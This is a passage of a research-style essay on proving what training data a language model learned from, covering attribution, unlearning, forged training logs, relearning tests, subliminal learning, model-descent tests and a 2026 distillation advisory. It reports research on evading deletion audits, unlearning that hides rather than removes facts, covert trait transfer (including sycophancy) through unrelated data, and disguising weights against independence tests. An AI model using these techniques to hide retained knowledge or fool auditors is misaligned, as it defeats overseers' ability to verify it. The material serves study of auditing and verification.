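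Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if the higher terms shrink fast enough. The only evidence so far that they do comes from microgpt, a tiny model trained on a list of names. Gunn predicted how deleting the 18 names containing an "x" would affect the model's loss on "max", and including the higher terms made the prediction more accurate. The amount of training required is still a serious obstacle. The constants in the proof imply roughly 80,000 repetitions of training for an error setting of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, although the microgpt test used only 500.

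None of these methods can assign credit to a document that the developer left out of the declared data. They would still rank some other document at the top. Even honest researchers often search only part of the data, as *Under the Influence* (2026) acknowledges about its own experiments. Without a complete training record, a low score for a restricted source is therefore weak evidence that the model did not learn from it.

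### Showing that a capability rests on permitted data

A developer can use attribution to look for an innocent explanation, much as Ed Sheeran's side pointed to "No Diggity" as an earlier source. In the enzyme case, the method might give its highest scores to published papers on CRISPR repeats. The developer could then remove those papers and anything similar, retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on them, and see whether the model still finds ART. If it's unclear whether Mestre's drafts were in the data, the developer could add them for this test.

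Suppose the model finds ART in 3 of 100 searches without the papers, and in 80 of 100 without the drafts. Only the first row of the table fits both results. The control without the drafts could not have established this alone, because the model would also find ART in 80 searches if the drafts were sufficient by themselves. The test without the papers shows that the drafts were not sufficient.

Removing the papers may also remove background that the model needed to understand the drafts. The model could then fail without the papers, even though the drafts might have been enough for a model that had learned the background elsewhere. The developer could also remove so much biology that the model would fail at any task of this kind. To guard against both problems, the developer should remove as little as possible, compare the result with that of a random deletion of the same size, and check that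 the stripped model can still learn similar facts from new documents.

Attribution may not find all the right papers. Yu and colleagues used it to choose documents to delete from a public benchmark of facts, then retrained the model. Even with their improvements, the best method cut accuracy on those facts by only 46%. But for this purpose, a poor ranking mostly hurts the developer. If the developer removes the wrong papers, the model will probably still find ART, and the developer won't have shown where the skill came from.

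## Does unlearning make a model as if it had never seen the source?

A developer may find out after training that it used a restricted source by mistake, and may want to be treated like a developer that never used it. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model to remove the effect of some of its training data, ideally until it matches a control model that never had the data. Retraining without the source can achieve this. Methods that use less computation usually change how the model behaves but leave much of what it learned in the weights.

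### Retraining without the source

In *exact unlearning*, the developer discards the affected model and trains again without the source, either from the beginning or from a checkpoint saved before any training on the source. If the developer found every copy, the new model's training data does not contain the source, though the model may still depend on it indirectly.

A developer can make retraining cheaper by preparing for deletions in advance. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) describes a method called SISA:

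1. The developer splits the data into separate shards and trains one model on each.
2. Within a shard, it adds the data one slice at a time and saves a checkpoint before each slice.
3. The finished system combines the predictions of all the models.
4. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it, starting from the checkpoint before that document's slice.

With 20 equal shards, deleting one document takes at most 5% of the computation needed to retrain everything. The saving shrinks quickly when the documents to be deleted are scattered across shards, a weakness that *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also mentions. If Mario Rodríguez Mestre's drafts were ten documents assigned to shards at random, they would fall into about eight of the 20 on average, and the developer would have to retrain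 up to 40% of the system. With fifty documents, that figure would rise to about 92%.

SISA also reduces accuracy, because each model learns from only one shard. In the experiments in *Machine Unlearning*, accuracy fell as the number of shards rose, especially on complex tasks. This loss is probably too large for a large language model, which benefits from learning from all its data together.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training a shared set of neurons on every document, while each source also activates its own fixed selection from a pool of extra neurons. Details specific to a source are meant to collect in its extra neurons, which the developer can later switch off. This should scale better than training a separate model for each source, but it isn't exact unlearning, because the shared neurons were also trained on the source.

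### Adjusting the finished model

*Approximate unlearning* changes the model's existing weights instead of retraining it. One simple method runs training in reverse on the source, so that each update makes the source's text less probable. Other methods disrupt the model's internal signals when it processes the source, or train it to make uncertain predictions about what comes next. Developers often also train the model on other data to protect its remaining abilities.

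In *amnesiac unlearning*, the developer records the updates that the source produced and later subtracts them. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* that some of the source's influence remains, because the source also affected later updates. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each number in the training data. The source is the number 8, which moves the weight to 4. The next number is 4, so the weight stays where it is. Subtracting the source's update returns the weight to 0, but a model trained only on the second number would have a weight of 2.

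The order of training causes a similar problem for methods that use only the source. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on the same four datasets, changing only the position of the one that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They then applied the same unlearning procedure to that dataset. With reverse training on a model of about a billion parameters, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 5.3 to 7.9 when the refusal data had come first, second or third, but by only 0.2 when it had come last. Unlearning also had the side effect of changing accuracy on school math problems, and in some models that change differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

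A control model trained on the other three datasets would be the same in all four cases, so four such different models can't all match it. Yu and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear model, the predictions of two models trained in different orders diverge exponentially as unlearning continues. Their result does not cover methods that also use the retained data.

### The same weights from different data

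A developer might try to prove deletion by showing that its weights are close to those of a model trained without the source. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this cannot work, because different datasets can produce the same weights. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Each training update depends on the average of the gradients in a batch of data.
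2. Different batches can have the same average. For a one-weight model that has to predict numbers, a batch of 2, 4 and 9 has the same effect as a batch of 4, 5 and 6, because both average 5.
3. A developer with a full log of its training run can look for a substitute for each batch that contained the source, and write the substitutes into the log.
4. A checker who replays the edited log gets nearly the same checkpoints, and may put the remaining difference down to rounding.

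The developer now has a log in which the source never appears, without having changed any weights. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. They prove that it gets easier with larger batches, whose averages vary less. On a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, they picked the best of many random batches of 1,000 images and came within about 10^−6 of the original update. They conclude that a developer can claim only to have followed a particular procedure, and needs evidence that an outsider can audit to support that claim.

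That seems right, although a forged log does not make the weights independent of the source. The developer chose the substitute batches because their updates imitate the source's, and would have had no reason to choose them without the source.

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues later measured the small differences that arise when someone honestly repeats a training step. Existing forging methods often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, which suggests that a checker who tolerates only ordinary rounding differences can catch forged logs.

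The checker could also demand a perfect match. Suliman and colleagues considered this unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable, but Gensyn's library for OPEN-1B has since made replays match to the last bit on different chips. A forger would then need a different batch of valid data with exactly the same effect. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for simple models, but nobody has proved this.

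Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, show how rare suitable substitutes are. They prove, under some smoothness assumptions, that the volume of data points that imitate a given update to within ε shrinks roughly as

ε^((*d* − *r*)/2)

*d* is the number of values in a data point, and *r* is roughly the number of directions in which the data can change with little effect on the update. With *d* = 100 and *r* = 2, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the volume by a factor of 10^49. A forger would therefore almost never find a substitute by chance. A deliberate search might still succeed, but Dixit and colleagues expect the resulting data to look unusual enough for an auditor to notice. They treat data as continuous numbers, so it's unclear how well the result applies to text.

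### Proving that the deletion took place

A developer can prove cryptographically that it followed an unlearning procedure, so a checker doesn't have to replay the training. In the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues, the developer keeps one list of hashes for the records it trains on and another for the records it has deleted. It publishes commitments to both lists and to the model. When a user asks for a record to be deleted, the developer moves its hash from the first list to the second, runs an agreed unlearning algorithm and proves that it did both correctly. Every later update comes with a proof that it added nothing from the deleted list, so the developer can't prove a deletion to the user and then put the record back.

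Proofs of training and deletion so far work only for tiny models. For a linear regression on 100 data points, the proof of training took about four and a half minutes. The proof that ten points had been deleted took between 53 seconds and five minutes, depending on the unlearning algorithm. For a neural network with four hidden neurons, the proof of training took 24 minutes.

The proof also shows only that the developer ran the agreed algorithm. If the two sides agreed on amnesiac unlearning, the proof is valid even though the source's effect on later updates remains. Because each record has its own identifier, a developer could add the same text again under another user's name. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave that problem outside their scope. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a later system based on zero-knowledge proofs, is also designed to resist forging.

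Without a proof of this kind, the data owner has to rely on tests that a dishonest developer may be able to pass. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, sorted existing verification methods into two types and designed unlearning procedures that evade both while retaining information from the data.

### What unlearned models still know

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal strictly. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the model's weights should be no different, apart from chance, than if the correct year were 1949.

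Researchers tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights by using facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. The retraining could not have taught the model the tested facts, so any it recovered must still have been in its weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy with every unlearning method that largely preserved their other abilities.

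Guessing accounts for part of that figure. If a model had scored 60% on questions with four choices, 88% of its accuracy would be about 53%, which is 79% of its original margin over chance. This is still strong evidence that the methods mostly hid the facts rather than removing them.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether a better unlearning method could solve the problem by matching the control model's outputs. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and a control on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control until the two gave almost identical outputs on text in both languages. When they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the control. A model that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same control learned Korean about as slowly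 as the control.

This is good evidence that even a nearly perfect match in outputs does not show that two models have the same knowledge in their weights. It also suggests unlearning first and then training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs, which Lee and colleagues found made relearning much slower. They also tried a version that needs less computation because it starts from a partly randomized copy of the unlearned model. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. The results were weaker on an existing model with 2 billion parameters, where the method lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88 points on average and other methods offered a similar trade-off.

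The remedy can also expose the new model to the source, which is a problem for a developer that wants to disown it. Lee and colleagues trained the new models on ordinary, unfiltered pretraining text. Unless the developer removes the source from that text, the new model is exposed to it during training, though it is trained to match the older model's predictions rather than the source's own words.

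Experiments have also found that unlearned models can resemble a retrained control in their answers but not in their internal activity. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) examined 234 unlearned models that handle both images and text. Among those that still worked well, 78% had moved closer to the retrained control's test scores, but 94% had moved farther from its internal activity. *GRIP* (2026) explains one way this can happen in mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few specialized parts of the network. Standard unlearning can train the model to send questions about the source to different parts, leaving the parts that store the answer intact.

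Unlearning may also miss other versions of the source. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that unlearning a single text had little effect on what a language model had learned from similar ones. If Mestre had pasted six versions of a draft into Claude, unlearning only the last one would probably have left most of the content in the model.

But a forgotten fact can return even when unlearning succeeded. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, found that models can often work out a forgotten fact from related knowledge, and propose unlearning that knowledge too. That makes sense for hazardous material, where the aim is to keep the model from having the answer at all. But if the related facts came from permitted sources, a control model could make the same deduction. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should judge unlearning against a reference model trained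 without the data. On that view, unlearning should not suppress an ability that the reference model also has.

### Can fast relearning reveal earlier exposure?

If unlearned models relearn the source unusually fast, an auditor could use relearning speed to test whether a model had trained on it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) gives some support for this. Two unlearning methods produced models that passed tests on their outputs, but after seeing five examples of the forgotten data, these models recovered sooner than models retrained without it. Another method, amnesiac unlearning, showed no recovery within the experiment's limits, so slow relearning does not prove that a model never trained on the source.

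The auditor needs to know how fast a model would learn the source if it had never seen it. Deeb and Roger consider the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with relearning tests. A model that knows a lot about phages and reverse transcriptases might learn Mestre's drafts quickly the first time it is trained on them, so the control needs the same permitted knowledge. The format of the retraining text needs to match too, because *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies similar sentence structure as a major reason that unlearned material comes back.

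*Compared to What?* (2026) tested several ways of detecting leftover knowledge in two small language models that had learned invented people's birthplaces. For comparison, it used models that had never learned these facts and models that had learned to hide them. The models that hid the facts passed every test of behavior, but *probes*, simple programs that look for a fact in a model's internal activity, still found the facts. After one common unlearning method, probes no longer found the facts, but the models relearned them quickly, so an auditor who used only probes would have cleared these models. The evidence is thin because, on one of the two models, the comparison of methods rests on just two training runs.

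*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result using its own measure of a model's internal knowledge. In unlearned models, the measure fell to the level found for facts the models had never known. However, other research had shown that light retraining can bring back some of the knowledge.

A matched control model is expensive, and a developer that has one hardly needs unlearning, since it could release the control instead. Other facts can sometimes serve as the control. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compared facts that a model had learned and lost with facts that it had encountered equally often but never learned. The model relearned the lost facts faster in all three runs, with an average advantage of 0.177 nats, a logarithmic unit of probability. First learning a wrong answer to a question gave no advantage in learning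 the right one (an average of −0.002), so the advantage came from having learned the particular fact, not just from practice with the question.

An auditor could apply this idea to a source that contains arbitrary details. Suppose Mestre had given each enzyme a random four-digit label. The auditor could train one copy of the model on the real labels and other copies on different random labels, then compare how fast they learn. If the model learned the real labels faster, general knowledge of biology could not explain the difference.

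Deeb and Roger note that some methods deliberately make retraining slower, so a dishonest developer could also use one to weaken the test. With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, a negative result would lower a 50% suspicion of earlier exposure to 17%. If such a method cut the power to 10%, the same result would lower it only to about 49%.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes avoided these difficulties by ordering companies to delete whole models. In 2021 it gave Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, 90 days to delete any models or algorithms that the company had developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had used facial images from users' photos to develop face recognition technology and had misled users about it. In 2022 WW International,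 formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent.

Under that wording, the FTC does not have to show how much the data contributed to a model. On a plain reading, a company could not keep its model by using approximate unlearning, because it would still have developed the model partly with the data, though it could train a new model without the data. Both companies settled, so no court decided in these cases how broadly the phrase applies.

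Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. FTC orders usually also require later compliance reports and let the agency demand documents and interview employees. This evidence is about what the company did, as Thudi and colleagues recommend, but it relies mainly on the company's word and does not let outsiders check each step.

An honest company also has to know what to delete. Fine-tuned versions of the model may be in use elsewhere, and a chatbot may still draw on the source through a search index or a store of past conversations. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that testing the model alone cannot show that the data is gone from such outside stores or that a later update won't bring it back. A company with poor records could sincerely swear that it had deleted everything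 while still running a model it built with the data.

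## What if the source reached the model second-hand?

A developer can keep every copy of a restricted source out of its training files and still produce a model that depends on it, because people and other models can pass on what they learned from it. The developer can then truthfully say that it excluded the source, but this doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from it. Some indirect routes bring the source's content into the files in another form, and others leave nothing in the files that anyone would recognize as coming from the source.

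### Reviews, translations and synthetic text

If Mario Rodríguez Mestre had published his work on the enzymes, a review article might quote two of his sentences and paraphrase the finding. A search for exact copies could find the quotation but would miss the paraphrase, which is more likely to help a model recognize ART.

Such a search also misses translations. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

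*Synthetic data*, text that one model generates for training another, can carry traces of the first model's training data. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on movie reviews or news articles and had it write new ones. They tried to tell from the synthetic text alone whether a given record had been in the original data, with an AUC of 0.71 for reviews and 0.66 for news. They had repeated each test record in the training data, so a record that appeared only once would presumably be harder to detect.

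A canary had to appear eight times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model itself. The model memorized random strings well but rarely included them in the movie reviews it generated, because they didn't fit. An owner who plants such strings might therefore catch a developer that trains on the source but miss one that trains on synthetic text from another model that did.

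Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) reports that Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly, partly on AI-generated images, including some from Midjourney. Adobe had promoted Firefly as "commercially safe" because it had trained the model mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of licensed images, whereas rivals such as Midjourney had scraped pictures from the internet. The AI-generated images came in through Adobe Stock and made up about 5% of the training data, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*.

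Adobe could have held a license for every file and still have built Firefly partly on scraped pictures, if some of the licensed images came from a model trained on them. Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024) quotes Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, who thought that the AI images probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe but did undermine the idea that it was unique. That seems right, because a customer's legal risk comes mostly from outputs that resemble a protected picture, whereas Adobe's marketing was about where the training images came from.

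The 5% figure doesn't show how much Firefly learned from Midjourney. An ideal control would replace Midjourney's images with ones from a second Midjourney trained without the scraped pictures, but Adobe couldn't make one. Adobe could instead have trained a version of Firefly without any AI-generated images. If that version did a task as well as the original, the skill probably didn't depend on Midjourney. If it did worse, the reason might be something Midjourney learned from pictures that nobody objects to.

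### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can also pick up a trait from another model's text even when the text has nothing to do with the trait, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and the student often came to favor the same animal.

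Their explanation relies on the teacher and student having the same starting weights, and a toy model shows roughly how it works. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0. Its liking for owls is *a*, and the numbers it writes depend on *a* + *b*. The teacher learns to like owls, which raises its *a* to 1 and changes its numbers. A student that imitates those numbers by gradient descent raises both weights to 0.5, so it gets half the teacher's liking for owls. If the student's numbers depended on *b* − *a* instead, imitating the same teacher would lower its *a* to −0.5.

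Cloud and colleagues found little or no transfer between different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested for it more thoroughly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using many training runs on small Pythia and OLMo models. They counted how many students favored the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
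|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of the Pythia–OLMo students above every control, so the effect still occurs without shared starting weights, but it is much weaker. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model named them in only a few percent.

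Part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only these frequencies. In Pythia models, the random draws still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. A filter that looks for words about animals would not catch this signal.

A preference is very different from a scientific finding, though. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether skills can pass in the same way between copies of one base model. They trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then had it answer unrelated questions. After training on those answers, a student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a variant that adjusted fewer of the weights. A control student, trained on the same questions as in the first version but with answers from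 a model that had not been trained to count letters, scored 26.6%. This is a good control for second-hand learning because the only change was which model wrote the answers.

They also invented a random function that turns four numbers into four others, which no web page could have contained. The teacher's predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the function's outputs. A student trained on the teacher's word lists and its probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens reached 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to real examples. A student trained only on the words the teacher wrote learned to answer with four numbers but did no better than always guessing the average.

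Mestre's finding is probably more like the random function than like a preference for owls, because it consists of specific facts. If a developer trained one model on his drafts and then trained another on arithmetic exercises written by the first, the second would probably learn very little about ART. Ordinary *distillation* is a much bigger concern, because the developer asks the teacher about the subject the student is meant to learn, and the teacher's answers state the facts outright.

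### Ratings and rewards

Developers often train a model on scores for its own answers, so the training files contain no text by the scorer. Tang and colleagues tried an extreme version in which the student model wrote all the continuations it trained on and the teacher model gave only its probabilities for each next token. The teacher's preference still passed to the student.

It can even be enough to choose which existing data to keep. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers took a set of prompts that each came with a preferred and a rejected answer. They gave every pair the score

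(teacher's preference for the better answer under a hidden instruction) − (its preference without the instruction)

where the instruction told the teacher, for example, to be sycophantic. They used these scores to select pairs for training. All five students that they trained on selected pairs showed more of the intended trait than students trained on random pairs, and four of the five were unrelated to the teacher. A perfect record of the training files would show only text from a public dataset. An auditor would also need to know how the developer chose it.

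Human raters can have the same effect. A biologist who has heard Mestre talk might prefer answers that mention repeats beside the gene, without thinking about where that idea came from. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, but ten bits are enough to single out one enzyme family among 1,024. To check for this, a developer could have biologists who don't know the work rate the same answers. If their ratings match the original ones as often as the ratings of two unexposed groups match each other, the original raters' inside knowledge probably made little difference.

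### Tests for descent from another model

If a developer is suspected of having built its model from someone else's, a tester can look for signs of descent in the weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that each layer contains thousands of interchangeable units, whose order depends on the random starting weights. Their basic test goes like this:

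1. The tester matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other.
2. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 to match unit 2, and so on. If the models started separately, the matches come in a random order.
3. The tester calculates how likely a random order would be to line up this well, which gives a p-value.

The test requires two models with the same architecture. Its p-value is exact regardless of what data the developers used, provided that one of the models started from random weights and its training treated all units alike. Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models, including 69 related pairs. Every related pair had an extremely small p-value, even one in which the developer had trained the descendant on another 750 billion tokens.

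A developer can defeat this test by shuffling its model's units, which doesn't change the outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that matches the units twice, using two different internal signals, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling reorders both signals in the same way, so the matchings still agree. The second test has no proven false positive rate, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs behaved like valid p-values. It still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced and retrained individual layers.

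The test had no misses in 69 pairs, but its true miss rate could still be around 4%. At that rate, and with a 5% false positive rate, an "independent" result would lower the probability that the weights were copied from 50% to about 4%. The real uncertainty is larger, because many of the pairs share a parent and a determined developer might find a disguise that the researchers didn't try.

But "independent" here means only that the two models started from separate random weights. Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent even if its developer distilled it from the other one. They also trained two models on the same data from different starting weights, and the tests correctly found no relationship. An "independent" result is therefore about equally likely whether or not distillation occurred (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so a 50% suspicion of distillation stays at 50%.

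*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data instead. Models memorize recent training text slightly better than older text. If Bob secretly built his model from Alice's, it should assign slightly higher probabilities to the text Alice used late in training. If Alice shuffled her data and Bob's model is independent of her training run, any correlation between her data order and his model's probabilities is due to chance, so the false positive rate is again exact.

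The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. With 10,000 sequences, a correlation of 0.01 is only as large as the noise. With a million, it is ten times as large as the noise. For more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was about 10^−8 or lower in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also showed that one of the original models, a widely used Pythia model, had apparently trained on a different version of the dataset from the one in its documentation.

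This method works without access to Bob's weights, but the tester needs Alice's training data in the order she used it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer reluctant to share all of this could disclose only part, such as the order of its Wikipedia articles. They mainly tested fine-tuned and merged models. A student model that Bob trained only on the outputs of Alice's model might inherit a faint trace of her training order, but without a measured detection rate, finding no trace is little evidence that he didn't distill her model.

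### The accusations against six Chinese companies

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), alleges that the six companies took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that they got around regional restrictions by buying access through intermediaries known as "transfer stations". The agencies call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique" but say these campaigns were malicious and violated the American companies' terms of use.

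China's foreign ministry dismissed "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry replied in *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) that distillation is a common and neutral technique, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials in talks in July had already defended distillation as standard practice, and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

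The reply that distillation is standard practice is relevant to whether it should be forbidden, but not to whether these companies did it. Alibaba's researchers described in an April 2025 paper how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. That doesn't establish that Alibaba broke OpenAI's terms, which restrict using outputs to develop competing models but allow exceptions.

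Sources differ on how much distillation has contributed to the Chinese models. The advisory calls it the core of the companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of tokens a company took doesn't show how much they contributed, because its model might have learned most of the same skills from other data.

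The advisory's entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list American models and the skills allegedly taken from them, but don't explain how the agencies know what went into training. Some details can't be right as written. The advisory names GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the two American models came out that August and September, so the original R1 can't have learned from either, though the agencies may mean later versions.

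The entry for Moonshot also affects the comparison of hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model it built K3.1 Pro from. If that is true, some of the skill that remained after Moonshot removed its security data could have come from Claude.

### What an accused company could offer

An accused company could answer a charge of copied weights by making its starting weights available for an independence test, but that wouldn't answer a charge of distillation. A better defense against distillation would be a verifiable record of every training stage that an outside auditor could search. The American companies may have logs of the answers they sent to suspicious accounts, so the auditor could compare hashes of those answers with the training files.

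Long matches would be strong evidence of distillation, but short ones would prove little, since two good models often give the same brief answer. The absence of matches would be weaker evidence of innocence, because the company might have translated or rewritten the answers, or bought them through a transfer station that the American company never identified.

The auditor could also test, without logs, whether text in the files came from a particular model. Kuditipudi and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model by checking whether a passage was more probable under that model than under versions that had repeated the last part of training with the data in a different order. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was about 0.001. The American company would have to supply such versions of its own model, and heavy editing of the text would probably hide the signal.

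The advisory recommends that American companies subtly change their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful. If the companies chose some harmless changes at random and recorded them, those changes would also work as canaries. An accused company could then let an auditor test its model for these changes. A negative result would help only if someone had measured how often a distilled model picks up such changes, including after translation.

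A company facing the broader charge that its model's abilities come from American models could repeat the later training without the suspect answers. Suppose the model solved 30% of coding tasks before that stage, 70% after the original training and 66% after the repeat. It would then have gained 36 of the 40 points without those answers. The company would still need to check the pretraining data, because people post a lot of AI-written text online. A model that introduces itself as Claude may do so only because it trained on web pages that contain Claude's answers.

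The company's record would have to cover its suppliers too, since a contractor might have used Claude to write examples that it sold as human work. If the company rewarded its model with scores from an American model, the record would also have to include the scoring model and its instructions. Some people propose presuming that a model is tainted if its developer built it from a tainted one, which would require tracing even further back.

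### Where to stop

Nearly everything a model learns came from somebody, so the rule restricting a source has to determine how far back an investigation goes. Copyright can cover a translation or close paraphrase of Mestre's drafts, but under *Feist* it does not cover the facts in them. If he published the finding and reviewers restated it, a model could learn that ART exists from the reviews without infringing his copyright, even though it would not have learned this without him.

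A trade secret loses its protection once it becomes generally known. Until then, a developer that gets it second-hand can still be liable in the United States if it knew, or should have known, that someone had obtained it improperly. Investigators then have to trace the leak and establish what the developer knew or should have known. Terms of use are narrower, because they usually bind only people who agreed to them. They would usually bind a company that buys a million answers from Claude, but not one that collects a few thousand from public web pages, even if both train on the same words.

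A promise not to train on users' conversations, like Anthropic's statement about transcripts, may not cover training on summaries of those conversations or on ratings by someone who has read them. A company that wants its promise to cover summaries and ratings should name them in it, and keep the records needed to check whether either was used in training.

Safety rules can cover the most second-hand material. A method for making a dangerous pathogen is still dangerous when a textbook prints it, so a developer that wants a model to lack the method has to remove the textbook's version too. O'Brien and colleagues' filter even removed a lot of ordinary biology, which no copyright owner could demand.

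## Who has to prove it, and to what standard?

In an American or English civil court, someone who accuses a developer of using a restricted source normally has to show that the developer more likely than not used it. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who says he cannot prove that Anthropic used his drafts, would lose under this rule. But the developer holds most of the evidence, including the training files, the code that selected them and the logs of the training run. A claimant who suspects the developer may have only the finished model as evidence.

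American courts mainly require the developer to hand over whatever evidence it has. Some European lawmakers want to go further, so that a developer with no evidence to hand over would usually lose.

### Searching the developer's files

In an American federal lawsuit, the claimant first has to file a complaint with enough specific facts to make the accusation plausible. Each side can then use *discovery* to demand relevant documents and data from the other, as long as the demand is proportionate to what is at stake.

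The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained models on millions of its articles. OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search its training data, but only on two virtual machines that OpenAI ran. By mid-November 2024 they had spent more than 150 hours searching. Then OpenAI's engineers erased the saved search results on one of the machines. The engineers recovered much of the material, but without its folder structure and file names, so the newspaper's lawyers said they could no longer use it to show where the copied articles had gone into OpenAI's models. The lawyers did not allege that the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspaper's side had requested.

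Discovery can also cover users' conversations with a model. In November 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The claimants' lawyers could search these conversations for articles that ChatGPT had recited, though finding none would do little to clear OpenAI.

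An innocent developer can benefit from inspection too. If an expert searches the complete training data and finds no copy of the source, that is good evidence that the source was excluded. However, the expert sees only the files that the developer supplies, and nothing in ordinary discovery shows that those files produced the weights. Courts rely instead on sworn statements and penalties for lying. An expert could provide better evidence by replaying randomly chosen training steps, if the developer had saved the necessary checkpoints and settings.

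### When the records are gone

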